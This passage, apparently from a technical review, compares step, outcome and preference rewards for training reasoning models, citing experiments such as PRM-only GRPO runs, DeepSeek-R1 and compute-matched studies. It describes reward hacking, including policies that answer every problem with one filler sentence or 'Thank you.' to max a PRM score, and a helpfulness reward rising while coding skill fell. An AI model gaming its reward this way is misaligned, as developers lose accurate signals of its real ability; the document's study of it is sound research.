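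In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using a PRM score as the only reward. They recorded the policy's accuracy but did not use it in training.

One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success after each step, and took its score for the last step as the reward. During training the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 percent.

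To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the policy's higher scores had come from better reasoning, the rewording should have changed them little.

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

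Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the policy's solutions removed 0.169 of that, so 43 percent of the gain depended on phrasing. The other 57 percent is hard to attribute to better reasoning, because the policy still failed almost every problem it trained on. Some of it may have come from features that rewording preserves, such as the order of the steps or the kind of mathematics the policy attempted.

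The other run used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which detects errors, and took the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error for the PRM to penalize, so the lowest step score stays high. The "Thank you." replies in PURE exploited the minimum in the same way.

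Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing more than they verify reasoning. Their training experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the policy was small and the problems were far too hard for it. It rarely produced a correct solution for even a perfect PRM to reward, and it could raise its score much more easily by writing more convincing wrong solutions, or no solution at all. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on easier problems with PRM scores alone, its accuracy improved considerably before the hacking began.

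The lack of an outcome reward is another limit, since few developers who have the answers would train without using them. But adding an outcome reward might not have changed much here, because a policy that fails almost every problem receives the same outcome reward for almost every solution. The differences within each group would still have come mainly from the PRM.

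## Step rewards compared with outcome-only rewards

A developer who can check final answers doesn't need step rewards to train a reasoning model. The case for using them anyway has three premises:

1. Outcome rewards are sparse, so the policy learns nothing from many of its attempts.
2. Outcome rewards reinforce bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer by luck.
3. Developers can make step scores reliable and cheap enough to fix these problems.

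There is good evidence that rewards can be sparse and that lucky solutions earn credit, but step rewards are only one remedy. The evidence for the premise about reliability and cost is much weaker.

### Sparse rewards

A group gives GRPO no learning signal when its rollouts all succeed or all fail. The table uses the earlier formula to show how often this happens in groups of eight.

| Success rate | Groups of eight that all agree |
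|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% |

Sparsity is therefore a problem mainly on tasks that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Training sets can contain many such tasks. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fix issues in real software. In 43.8 percent of the sampled groups, all eight attempts had the same result when run to the end.

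Sampling more attempts per task helps only modestly. In an experiment with similar agents, *SWE-growth* (2026) doubled the attempts per task from four to eight, and the share of groups with mixed results rose from 49.4 to 55.3 percent. With the same success rate on every task, the share would have risen to about 75 percent. The difference suggests that many tasks were far too hard or far too easy for the policy.

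Yao and colleagues tried a different reward, Contextual Early Reward (CER). Each attempt stops after 40 turns, and a judge model scores the unfinished attempt against criteria for that task, such as whether the agent found the relevant code. A stronger model writes the criteria beforehand by comparing earlier attempts that passed the software's tests with attempts that failed. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The judge often gave different scores to attempts whose final results were identical, so training with CER still used 83 percent of the groups that a pass-or-fail reward would have wasted.

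The policy was Qwen 3.5 9B, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Averaged over three splits of the benchmark, the policy solved 44.5 percent of test tasks before training, 49.7 percent after training on test results and 51.6 percent after training with CER. Training on test results but updating only the first 40 turns gave 49.8 percent, so the shorter updates alone do not explain the gain. CER used 52.7 percent fewer tokens during training, including the judge's. That figure excludes the earlier attempts, which had to be completed and tested before the stronger model could write its criteria. CER's lead of 1.9 points is small, and the published margins of error do not cover variation between training runs.

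CER gives each attempt a single score, and every token in the 40 turns receives the same advantage. Yao and colleagues also checked whether CER could work as a PRM. The average score rose from 0.43 after 10 turns to 0.85 after 100, although the attempts' final results were the same throughout, so a step reward based on the change in score would mostly reward agents for continuing. The experiment supports the premise that outcome rewards are sparse, but it addressed the problem with a more discriminating judgement of the whole attempt.

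A simpler remedy is to reward an attempt for the fraction of tests it passes, as the comparison runs did. This distinguishes some attempts that pass-or-fail scoring would treat alike. Another is to choose better problems. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, predicted the policy's success on 24 candidate problems at a time and trained mostly on the six closest to a success rate of one half. With the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy on MATH problems by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of those results, so sparse rewards were not reducing accuracy much on these problems.

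### Learning from outcomes in theory

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, giving a single reward for a long solution has a limited disadvantage compared with rewarding every step, although the single reward seems to contain much less information.

Their Theorem 1 starts with n solutions that a fixed policy has written, each with only its total reward. A developer has a set of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, as measured by squared error. Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its average reward under the function the developer picked. With probability at least 1 − δ,

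|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidates ÷ δ) ÷ n)

where H is the number of steps and C measures coverage. The developer can then use the recovered step rewards with any method designed for step-level data. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data are no harder to learn from than process data, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

Polynomial factors can still be large. To keep this bound the same, the developer needs eight times as many solutions when they are twice as long, and a thousand times as many when they are ten times as long. The theorem gives an upper bound, so the true requirement may be smaller, but it does not establish that outcome data are nearly as good as step data in practice.

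The coverage number C is the largest factor by which π reaches a situation and takes a particular step there more often than the data-collecting policy does. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the situation depends only on how many steps the agent has taken. The data-collecting policy picks each option half the time, while π always takes the first. π takes the first option twice as often at every step, so C is 2, but it follows its complete path 2^20 times as often, or about a million times. Surprisingly, the theorem requires only the step-level ratio of 2 for outcome data, even though each reward belongs to a complete path.

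This benefit largely disappears in text generation, because each situation consists of all the text so far, so covering single steps becomes as hard as covering whole solutions. If the 20 choices were lines of text, C would also be a million.

The theorem also assumes an offline setting, where learning uses a fixed collection of solutions. Reasoning models usually train online, with new solutions sampled from the latest policy for each update. This keeps the data close to the policy, but Theorem 1 does not describe this repeated sampling and updating. The theorem does not solve the problem of sparse rewards either. If the data-collecting policy almost never produces a correct solution, its data will give extremely poor coverage of a policy that often does.

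The theorem is also limited because its process data are step rewards that add up to the outcome reward. When only a correct final answer is rewarded, every earlier step reward is zero, so the outcome data already contain all the process data. Human judgements of whether each step is correct would add new information, but the theorem does not show how much that information would help.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical benefit of process supervision probably comes from the limitations of training algorithms. That seems right, but step rewards could still help a lot, because GRPO has such a limitation. It gives every token in a solution the same advantage.

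### Bad steps in lucky solutions

Uesato and colleagues published the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in 2022. On grade-school word problems, training on outcomes led to about as many wrong final answers as training on process feedback and needed fewer labels. But getting correct reasoning steps required either process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. A reward model trained only on outcomes could partly imitate process feedback.

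People often cite this work for reducing reasoning errors from 14.0 to 3.4 percent. Those figures count errors only among solutions with a correct final answer. They compare the previous best result with the best that Uesato and colleagues achieved, so they don't isolate the effect of replacing outcome feedback with process feedback. They do confirm that bad reasoning can be common even among solutions with correct answers.

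*Let's Verify Step by Step* revisited the question in 2023 with a stronger model, many more human labels and the harder MATH problems. It compared reward models by how well they chose among finished solutions, and it did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them. The PRM rated each solution by multiplying its predicted probabilities that the individual steps were correct. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions gave these results:

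| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| PRM | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 61.3% |

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so OpenAI ran a more controlled comparison. It trained three sets of smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. One set was trained on the large PRM's labels for each step, the second on its label for each whole solution, and the third on a check of the final answer. The step labels worked best and the answer check worked worst.

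This design separates two possible benefits of process supervision, and both appeared, at least for choosing solutions. The verdicts worked better than the answer check because the large PRM could reject lucky solutions, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The step labels worked better than the verdicts because they also located the error. OpenAI cautioned that MATH may exaggerate the problem of lucky solutions, and considered the verdicts a fairer baseline than the answer check.

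These results are weak evidence of how well a PRM would train a policy, because the PRM only chose among solutions from a fixed model. During reinforcement learning, the PRM's scores also change the policy, making it more likely to write whatever the PRM overrates, including the padding and empty replies described in the previous section.

Coding agents have a similar problem, since a careful repair and a clumsy one both earn a 1 if they pass the tests. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) proposes comparing the passing attempts in each group and giving the better ones more credit. Suppose two attempts out of four pass. Without division by the standard deviation, each has an advantage of 0.5. If a judge gives the better attempt a quality factor of 1 and the worse one 0.5, their advantages become 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying both by 4/3 restores the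 original total of 1, giving 0.67 and 0.33. An attempt that cheated, for instance by using a leaked answer, counts as a failure.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports training a large language model with this kind of redistribution. Like CER, the method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it can favour good solutions over poor ones without the developer scoring any steps, but it would not distinguish a good step from a bad one within the same attempt.

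### Training on outcomes alone

The best-known evidence that step rewards are unnecessary comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two main models in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek started from a base model and did not first train it on worked solutions. It gave equal weight to a reward for correct answers, which a program checked, and a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

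Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's solutions also became much longer. It began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although no reward specifically encouraged either habit.

This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can be sufficient. However, the base model was capable, so sparse rewards were probably only a mild problem. DeepSeek used groups of 16 rollouts, and on a problem with a success rate of 15.6 percent, the rollouts would all succeed or all fail in only about 7 percent of groups. A much weaker model, or one trained on much harder problems, might never succeed often enough to begin learning.

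DeepSeek gives two reasons for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks: the models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process. Both objections apply equally to learned models that judge whole solutions and to those that judge steps. They concern the source of the reward, so a program that checked individual steps would avoid most of these problems. DeepSeek later used preference reward models for general tasks, where it had no program to check the response.

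In the first version of its R1 report, published in January 2025, DeepSeek also raised objections to PRMs in particular, in a section on unsuccessful attempts. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. DeepSeek found automatic labels unsatisfactory, and human labels are hard to collect at scale. It accepted that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

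The scale of the training makes that judgement plausible. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates with 512 solutions in each, or about 5.3 million solutions. At that scale, scoring every step adds a lot of compute even if each score takes little, and sampling eight completions after every step would have been infeasible. But DeepSeek did not publish an equally large run with a PRM, so we cannot tell from its results how much a good PRM would have added.

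### Recent comparisons with small models

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the rewards more directly by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and changing only the reward between runs. The process reward was the fraction of the solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the solution had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model answered 33.13 percent of the test problems correctly.

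| Process weight | Outcome weight | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73 |

The process reward alone did best, 2.6 points ahead of the closest mixture and ten points ahead of the outcome reward alone. Adding a small amount of process reward to the outcome reward seemed to lower the score by 4.45 points, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. With 1,319 test problems, that drop is a little over twice its standard error from test sampling. Variation between training runs would add further uncertainty, so I think the drop is too uncertain to support a theory.

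The ten-point lead over the outcome reward is harder to dismiss, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of scoring individual steps. The process reward used the calculations in the reference solutions, while the outcome reward used only their final answers. The method also averaged the step scores into one reward for the whole solution, so GRPO could not give a correct step more credit than an incorrect one in the same solution. The lead may have come from the additional information in the reference solutions, or from a graded reward that gave partly correct attempts some credit. A developer without reference solutions could not use this process reward.

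Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied the process weight on artificial logic tasks. Their 107-million-parameter model read stories about people exchanging objects and about family relationships. A deductive question might ask who has an object at the end, while an abductive question might ask for an event missing from the story. With a process weight of λ, the reward was

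λ × (1 if the whole written reasoning matches the reference) + (1 − λ) × 1

when the answer was correct, and 0 when it was wrong. With λ = 0.8, a correct answer with faulty reasoning earned 0.2 and a fully correct solution earned 1.

Training on the answer alone made the model worse at abductive questions than it was before reinforcement learning. A process weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent this. Deductive performance was best at a weight of 0.8, while results on the other two kinds of task varied without a clear pattern.

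These results favour checking the reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning matched the reference. Training on the answer alone did not reward matching the reference reasoning, so the comparison would favour process rewards even if they did not improve the answers. Each setting also had only one training run. The check on the reasoning was all-or-nothing, so it rewarded only complete solutions, not good steps within failed ones.

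The *FaithMed* experiment described earlier tests granularity better because it compared one rubric score per solution with one per step. The step scores led to clearly higher accuracy, at least for models that had not first trained on worked solutions.

### Agents that search or edit

Step rewards seem especially suited to tasks with many actions, because it is hard to tell from the final result which action was responsible. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent called ReasonRAG on separate judgements of its search queries, the evidence it extracted and its answers. On five question-answering benchmarks, it did better than Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes, with about 5,000 training questions compared with 90,000 for Search-R1.

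But the number of questions is a poor measure of the total computation, because ReasonRAG obtained its step judgements by exploring many possible continuations of each question. The two agents also used different training algorithms, with ReasonRAG learning from pairs of better and worse steps. The result is good evidence that process feedback can use a limited set of questions efficiently, but it doesn't show that the same algorithm would have done worse with outcome rewards.

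*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports less favourable results for step rewards in video-editing agents. Training on outcomes alone raised the overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a PRM with a fixed weight gave lower scores than outcomes alone on three of the four task types. The PRM helped overall only when its weight fell during training.

### The same computing budget

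Many comparisons give each method the same number of updates. This favours rewards that take more compute, because a developer using outcome rewards could put the saved compute into more updates. Singh and colleagues ran 1,668 training runs on six small models to find out how much this matters.

The main step reward, progress, was the change in the estimated chance of success over each segment of a solution. Each solution was cut at five points into six segments, and four continuations were sampled from each cut to estimate that chance. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems, training with this reward scored 1.5 points higher than outcome-only GRPO after the same number of updates.

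Training with the step reward used 91 percent of its tokens on continuations. A budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 50 updates with the step reward and 584 with outcome-only rewards. At that budget, in a study with five random seeds, training with the step reward scored 14.3 points lower than training with outcome-only rewards. Singh and colleagues then repeated the comparison with twelve new seeds and fewer continuations.

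| Continuations from each cut | Points behind, equal tokens | Points behind, equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because generating continuations in large batches takes less time per token than updating the policy. The step reward still did worse than the outcome-only reward in every seed. It was also 8 to 10 points behind at equal tokens with three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so there was no sign of the gap disappearing as models grew.

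Singh and colleagues also tested whether the reward pushed the policy in the right direction. They compared the update it produced with an independent estimate of the update that would most improve accuracy, looking only at the part that GRPO could not have produced by giving whole solutions different weights. The average cosine between the two was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction, which is about as good as one could hope for from sampled step scores.

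Even so, in another experiment with equal numbers of updates, adding the reward with a small weight changed the result by at most three points in either direction. A weight of 5 lowered it by 12.4 points. With that weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent during training, while the cosine stayed above 0.96. The policy's choices became much more random, and it moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as with a small weight. A step reward can therefore be accurate about individual steps and still ruin a training run if its weight is too large.

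The evidence on larger models is more limited. In 43 runs with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, no version of the step reward beat the average gain from outcome-only rewards. Earlier experiments with PRIME and VPPO, on models of about this size, were more favorable to step rewards.

These results are compatible because the methods require very different amounts of computation. Singh and colleagues' main reward requires sampling new continuations during every update. PRIME and VPPO add comparatively little time to each update, and PRIME learned fast enough to more than offset the added time. I know of no comparably careful test at matched compute for models the size of DeepSeek-R1, so the common claim that step rewards save computation remains unproven at that scale, where it would matter most.

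The continuations also have some value as training data. When Singh and colleagues trained on them instead of discarding them, and took several optimiser steps on each batch, the step-reward score rose by 7.7 points at equal tokens. The same kind of reuse lowered the score of outcome-only GRPO by 5.9 points. The 7.7-point gain closed only about half of the gap, in pilot runs with three seeds, but it suggests that a better design could make sampled step rewards less wasteful.

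### Proofs

Final answers are least useful for grading proofs. The question already contains the statement to be proved, so there is no answer to match. A proof with a serious gap may end with the same sentence as a correct one, so a developer has to judge the argument itself.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this for proofs in ordinary language. Their verifier reads a proof, describes any problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 otherwise. A verifier could learn to give the right score while inventing faults to justify it, so the researchers also trained a model to check whether the reported problems were real.

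The verifier's score then served as a reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs, and part of its reward depended on how accurate those assessments were. With a lot of test-time computation, the system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

Either side could reasonably cite this as a success. The verifier examines the reasoning, as advocates of process supervision want, but it gives one score to the whole proof, so the policy gets no direct signal about which lines deserved credit. The success suggests that training on proofs requires judging the reasoning but may not require scoring each step separately. The training also required rewards from a learned judge, which DeepSeek had avoided for R1-Zero.

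Outcome and process rewards differ much less when a formal proof checker such as Lean checks the work. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so rewarding an accepted proof also rewards correct steps. Two errors cannot cancel out to give a valid proof, as they can to give a correct answer in the pencil problem, but the formal statement might still fail to express the theorem the developer had in mind.

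Assigning credit is still a problem, because a formal proof with one bad line out of fifty earns the same 0 as a proof that is wrong from the start. Lean reports where checking failed, so a developer can reward the lines before that point without training a PRM or hiring annotators. Those lines are valid but may not be useful, since a policy could write true statements that never bring it closer to the theorem. Rewarding progress would still require an estimate of the chance of completing the proof.

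### The safety argument

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* also argues that process supervision is easier for people to interpret and more directly rewards a model for "following a human-endorsed chain-of-thought". An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so training may strengthen methods that people would reject if they saw them. A person who marks each step can reject a bad method even when it leads to the right answer.

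The paper also argued that this safety benefit did not reduce performance, since the PRM was better than the outcome reward model at finding correct solutions. That was a reasonable inference from the experiments, but they only tested how well the reward models chose among finished solutions. R1-Zero and the failures of PRMs in reinforcement learning make it much less clear that a developer can use the safer reward and still get the best performance.

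The argument that process supervision is safer also depends on what the step scores measure. Human labels, and PRMs that imitate them well, reward reasoning that people endorse. Scores based on sampled completions reward any step that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person would approve of it. A PRM trained on these completion-based scores still scores each step, but without the human judgement that the safety argument relies on.

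Even with human labels, rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Step rewards may not even produce reasoning that reads well, as an experiment by Palandye and colleagues illustrates. In a sample of 45 problems, the written reasoning was logically valid in 10 cases after training on the process reward alone, compared with 18 after training on outcomes and 25 before any training. The model trained on process rewards had the most correct answers on the full test, but its solutions were long and often contradicted themselves. Combining 90 percent process reward with 10 percent outcome reward gave 27 valid solutions, the most of any condition they checked.

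## Step rewards compared with human-feedback rewards

A program can check that a tutor's reply to the pencil problem reaches 43, but it can't check whether the explanation would help a pupil, because there is no single correct explanation to compare the reply with. Preference rewards are used for requests like this. Training with preference rewards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

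### Learning from comparisons

People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. In one of their examples, someone asked several models who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer, but the comparison does not record whether they chose it for the name or the advice.

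To turn such choices into a reward, developers usually replace a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. In the standard design, according to Lambert, the model takes the request and the whole response as input and computes the score at the last token.

The Bradley–Terry formula from the first section converts the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers the first response. Suppose the reply that explains the pencil problem scores 1.4 and the bare equations score 0.2. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the explanation is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.2), or 77 percent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual choice. This loss is 0.26 if the person chose the explanation and 1.46 if the person chose the equations. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores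 is also about 3.3 times as large if the person chose the equations.

If 77 out of 100 people prefer the explanation, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(77 ÷ 23), which is again about 1.2. The scores therefore measure how consistently people choose one reply over another, not how strongly they prefer it. A slight improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger difference in scores than a major one that divides opinion. If half of the annotators want short replies and half want long ones, the two kinds of reply get equal scores, and the reward reflects neither group's preference.

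### What the two rewards can judge

Tone, politeness, creativity and safety are hard to define by a single correct response, but people can often recognise them. A preference reward model can learn to score these qualities. It also learns how people trade one against another, so nobody has to choose the weights.

A comparison between two whole replies usually provides no information about which step was good. If a two-step reply scores 1.4, the steps could be worth 1.0 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 1.0, and both splits would fit the comparison equally well. Many comparisons between replies that share steps could in principle distinguish the two cases, but long pieces of writing rarely share steps exactly. The implicit step rewards described earlier divide a comparison-based score among an agent's actions, but the labels provide no check on the division.

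People can also judge single steps, as OpenAI's annotators did for PRM800K. A reward trained on those labels is both a human-feedback reward and a process reward. The table compares the more typical cases, a preference for a whole response and a score for one step.

| | Preference reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | How likely people are to prefer this response to another | A step's correctness, value or progress |
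| Labels | One choice for each pair of responses | One judgement for each step, or many sampled completions |
| Tasks | Almost any request whose responses people can compare | Mostly mathematics, code and agents |
| Typical errors | High scores for length, polish or a confident tone | High scores for fluent mistakes, padding or empty replies |

Comparing two solutions takes one decision, while marking each step of a 15-step solution may take 15. Ranking several responses at once takes even less work per comparison. Lambert notes that annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked four to nine responses at a time. Nine ranked responses give 36 pairs, although the pairs overlap so much that training on them separately causes overfitting. Comparisons save less work on hard problems, because a person choosing between two long proofs has to check both, which may take as long as marking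 their steps.

Preference rewards still cover more kinds of task, but the gap is narrowing. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes process rewards for agents and for reasoning about images. Process rewards that depend on checking the outcome are harder to extend. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' method treats the PRM scores of right and wrong answers differently. They write that tasks without a checkable answer would need another way to sort the solutions, such as a learned evaluator.

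### How many comparisons it takes

In Theorem 4, Jia and colleagues extend their result about outcome rewards to comparisons between solutions. They assume that a reference policy generates n pairs of solutions, that each solution has a true total reward between 0 and V, and that people choose within each pair exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The developer then picks the candidate reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

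For a solution from policy π and another from policy π′, let D be the true difference in reward and D̂ the difference under the function the developer picked. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average of |D̂ − D| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × V × e^(2V) × √(C × log(number of candidates ÷ δ) ÷ n)

where H is the number of steps and C is the larger of the two policies' coverage numbers. Knowing the differences is enough to find a good policy. If π is the best policy under the learned reward and π′ is the truly best one, then the learned reward ranks π at least as high as π′, so the true shortfall of π can't exceed the average error.

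The bound has the same form as the one for outcome rewards, apart from the factor V × e^(2V), which grows very quickly. If V rises from 1 to 2, keeping the bound the same requires about 218 times as many comparisons. If the developer accepts twice the error because the range has doubled, it still requires about 55 times as many.

When nearly everyone prefers the same response, their choices give little information about the size of the reward difference. A difference of 0 means that people split evenly, and a difference of 1 means that 73 percent prefer the better response. A few dozen comparisons can often tell these two apart. Differences of 5 and 6 correspond to 99.3 and 99.8 percent, and telling those apart takes thousands of comparisons. The developer can't avoid the problem by rescaling the rewards, because under the formula a difference of 1 always means 73 percent.

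The exact size of the difference in reward between two responses matters when a change to the policy adds a small risk of a terrible response but slightly improves all the others. People will almost always reject a reply that recommends a dangerous drug dose, so their choices show that it is worse but not how much worse. An annotator who marks a step as wrong supplies its score directly, so step labels avoid this problem.

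Jia and colleagues describe the exponential dependence as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model, not a weakness of their proof, and note that it recurs throughout the theory of RLHF. They seem right about the exponential growth, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the exact factor could be too pessimistic. The theorem also assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which real annotators do only roughly. For written text, C can be as enormous as it was for outcome rewards.

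### The second stage of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek combined preference rewards with outcome rewards in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1. This stage started from Dev3, a checkpoint trained on about 800,000 worked examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning solutions, mostly sampled from an earlier checkpoint, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward in this stage was

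reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

For mathematics, code and logic, the reasoning reward came from rules, as it had for R1-Zero. For other requests, the general reward combined a reward model's score with a reward for the right format. Earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese, so there was also a language reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.

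DeepSeek scored responses to general requests with one of two reward models, depending on which dataset the request came from. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, rather than a person, judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, so that the model would not simply learn to reward length. It trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe" rather than compared with another.

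DeepSeek's safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with how the policy reasoned. But GRPO gave every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a high-scoring summary also made the reasoning before it more likely, even if that reasoning was poor.

The stage lasted 1,700 updates. DeepSeek added the general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400, because it had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one documented run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek attributes such failures to biases and errors in the reward model. The helpfulness comparisons also contained no reasoning questions, so that reward was unlikely to fall when the policy got worse at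 programming.

The table shows the results before and after the whole stage.

| Benchmark | Dev3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult open-ended requests) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH500 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |

The largest percentage-point gains were on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, while the AIME gain amounts to half a problem out of 30. The comparison can't establish that the preference rewards caused the larger gains or that they did no harm to mathematics. The stage also included 1,300 updates without preference rewards, and the last 400 updates introduced new kinds of request along with those rewards. To isolate the effect of the preference rewards, DeepSeek would have had to compare this run with an otherwise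 identical one without them. The stage had no step rewards, so it provides no evidence on whether those would have worked better.

The AlpacaEval and ArenaHard gains may also overstate how much people would prefer the new responses. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on both benchmarks and saw only the final summary, the same part that the helpfulness model scored. DeepSeek-V3 had also used ArenaHard's judging format to label the training pairs. On January 24, 2025, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. These votes are some evidence from people of the finished model's quality, but there is no such ranking for Dev3.

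Preference rewards don't always hurt reasoning. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used them before verifiable rewards instead of after, and reported that they substantially improved reasoning, partly by making responses less verbose.

### Training experiments

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that directly compares preference, outcome and process rewards by training the same reasoning model separately on each. The closest experiments compare two kinds of reward, or use a preference reward to test something else.

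Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason before answering everyday requests. A reward model trained on human preferences scored only the final response. For each run, they trained a matching model that answered without reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting point, the reasoning model averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks, compared with 35.8 for the model that didn't reason. The reasoning models also began to list a request's constraints and revise their plans, so a model can learn useful reasoning habits from a preference reward that doesn't score its reasoning steps.

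Both models had the same reward, so this experiment measures the benefit of reasoning, not of preference rewards. Bhaskar and colleagues' models scored 10 to 25 points higher on chat and creative writing than reasoning models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics, but the two sets of models differed in training data and method as well as reward.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares, on mathematics, a learned reward model, a program that checks answers, and a combination of the two. The combination did best. It uses the program to separate right answers from wrong ones, then the reward model to rank solutions within each group. The reward model can also give some credit to correct answers that the program rejects because its rules are too strict.

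*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, compares a reward for the final answer with one that also requires valid reasoning. Requiring valid reasoning raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 37.1 to 41.7 percent and that of Qwen3-14B-Base from 43.2 to 47.1 percent.

These results can't be combined into a ranking of the three rewards, because the experiments used different models and tasks. The choice of task would also largely determine which reward did best, because a preference reward is at a disadvantage on competition problems and an outcome reward can't score a poem. A fairer test would use a task such as mathematics tutoring, where a program can check the answer, a PRM can score the steps and pupils can choose the explanation they prefer. It would have to report correctness and preference separately, since the best reward for one may not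 be the best for the other.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Developers usually train them as they would a policy, with an outcome reward of 1 if the choice matches a person's and 0 otherwise. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., ACL, 2026) found that such models often make the right choice for poor reasons.

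A reward model's rationale consistency is the share of annotators' reasons that it also gives. To measure it, researchers took comparisons for which annotators had explained their choices, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into three to seven separate points. The reward model then listed its own reasons, and another language model matched them one to one with the annotators' points.

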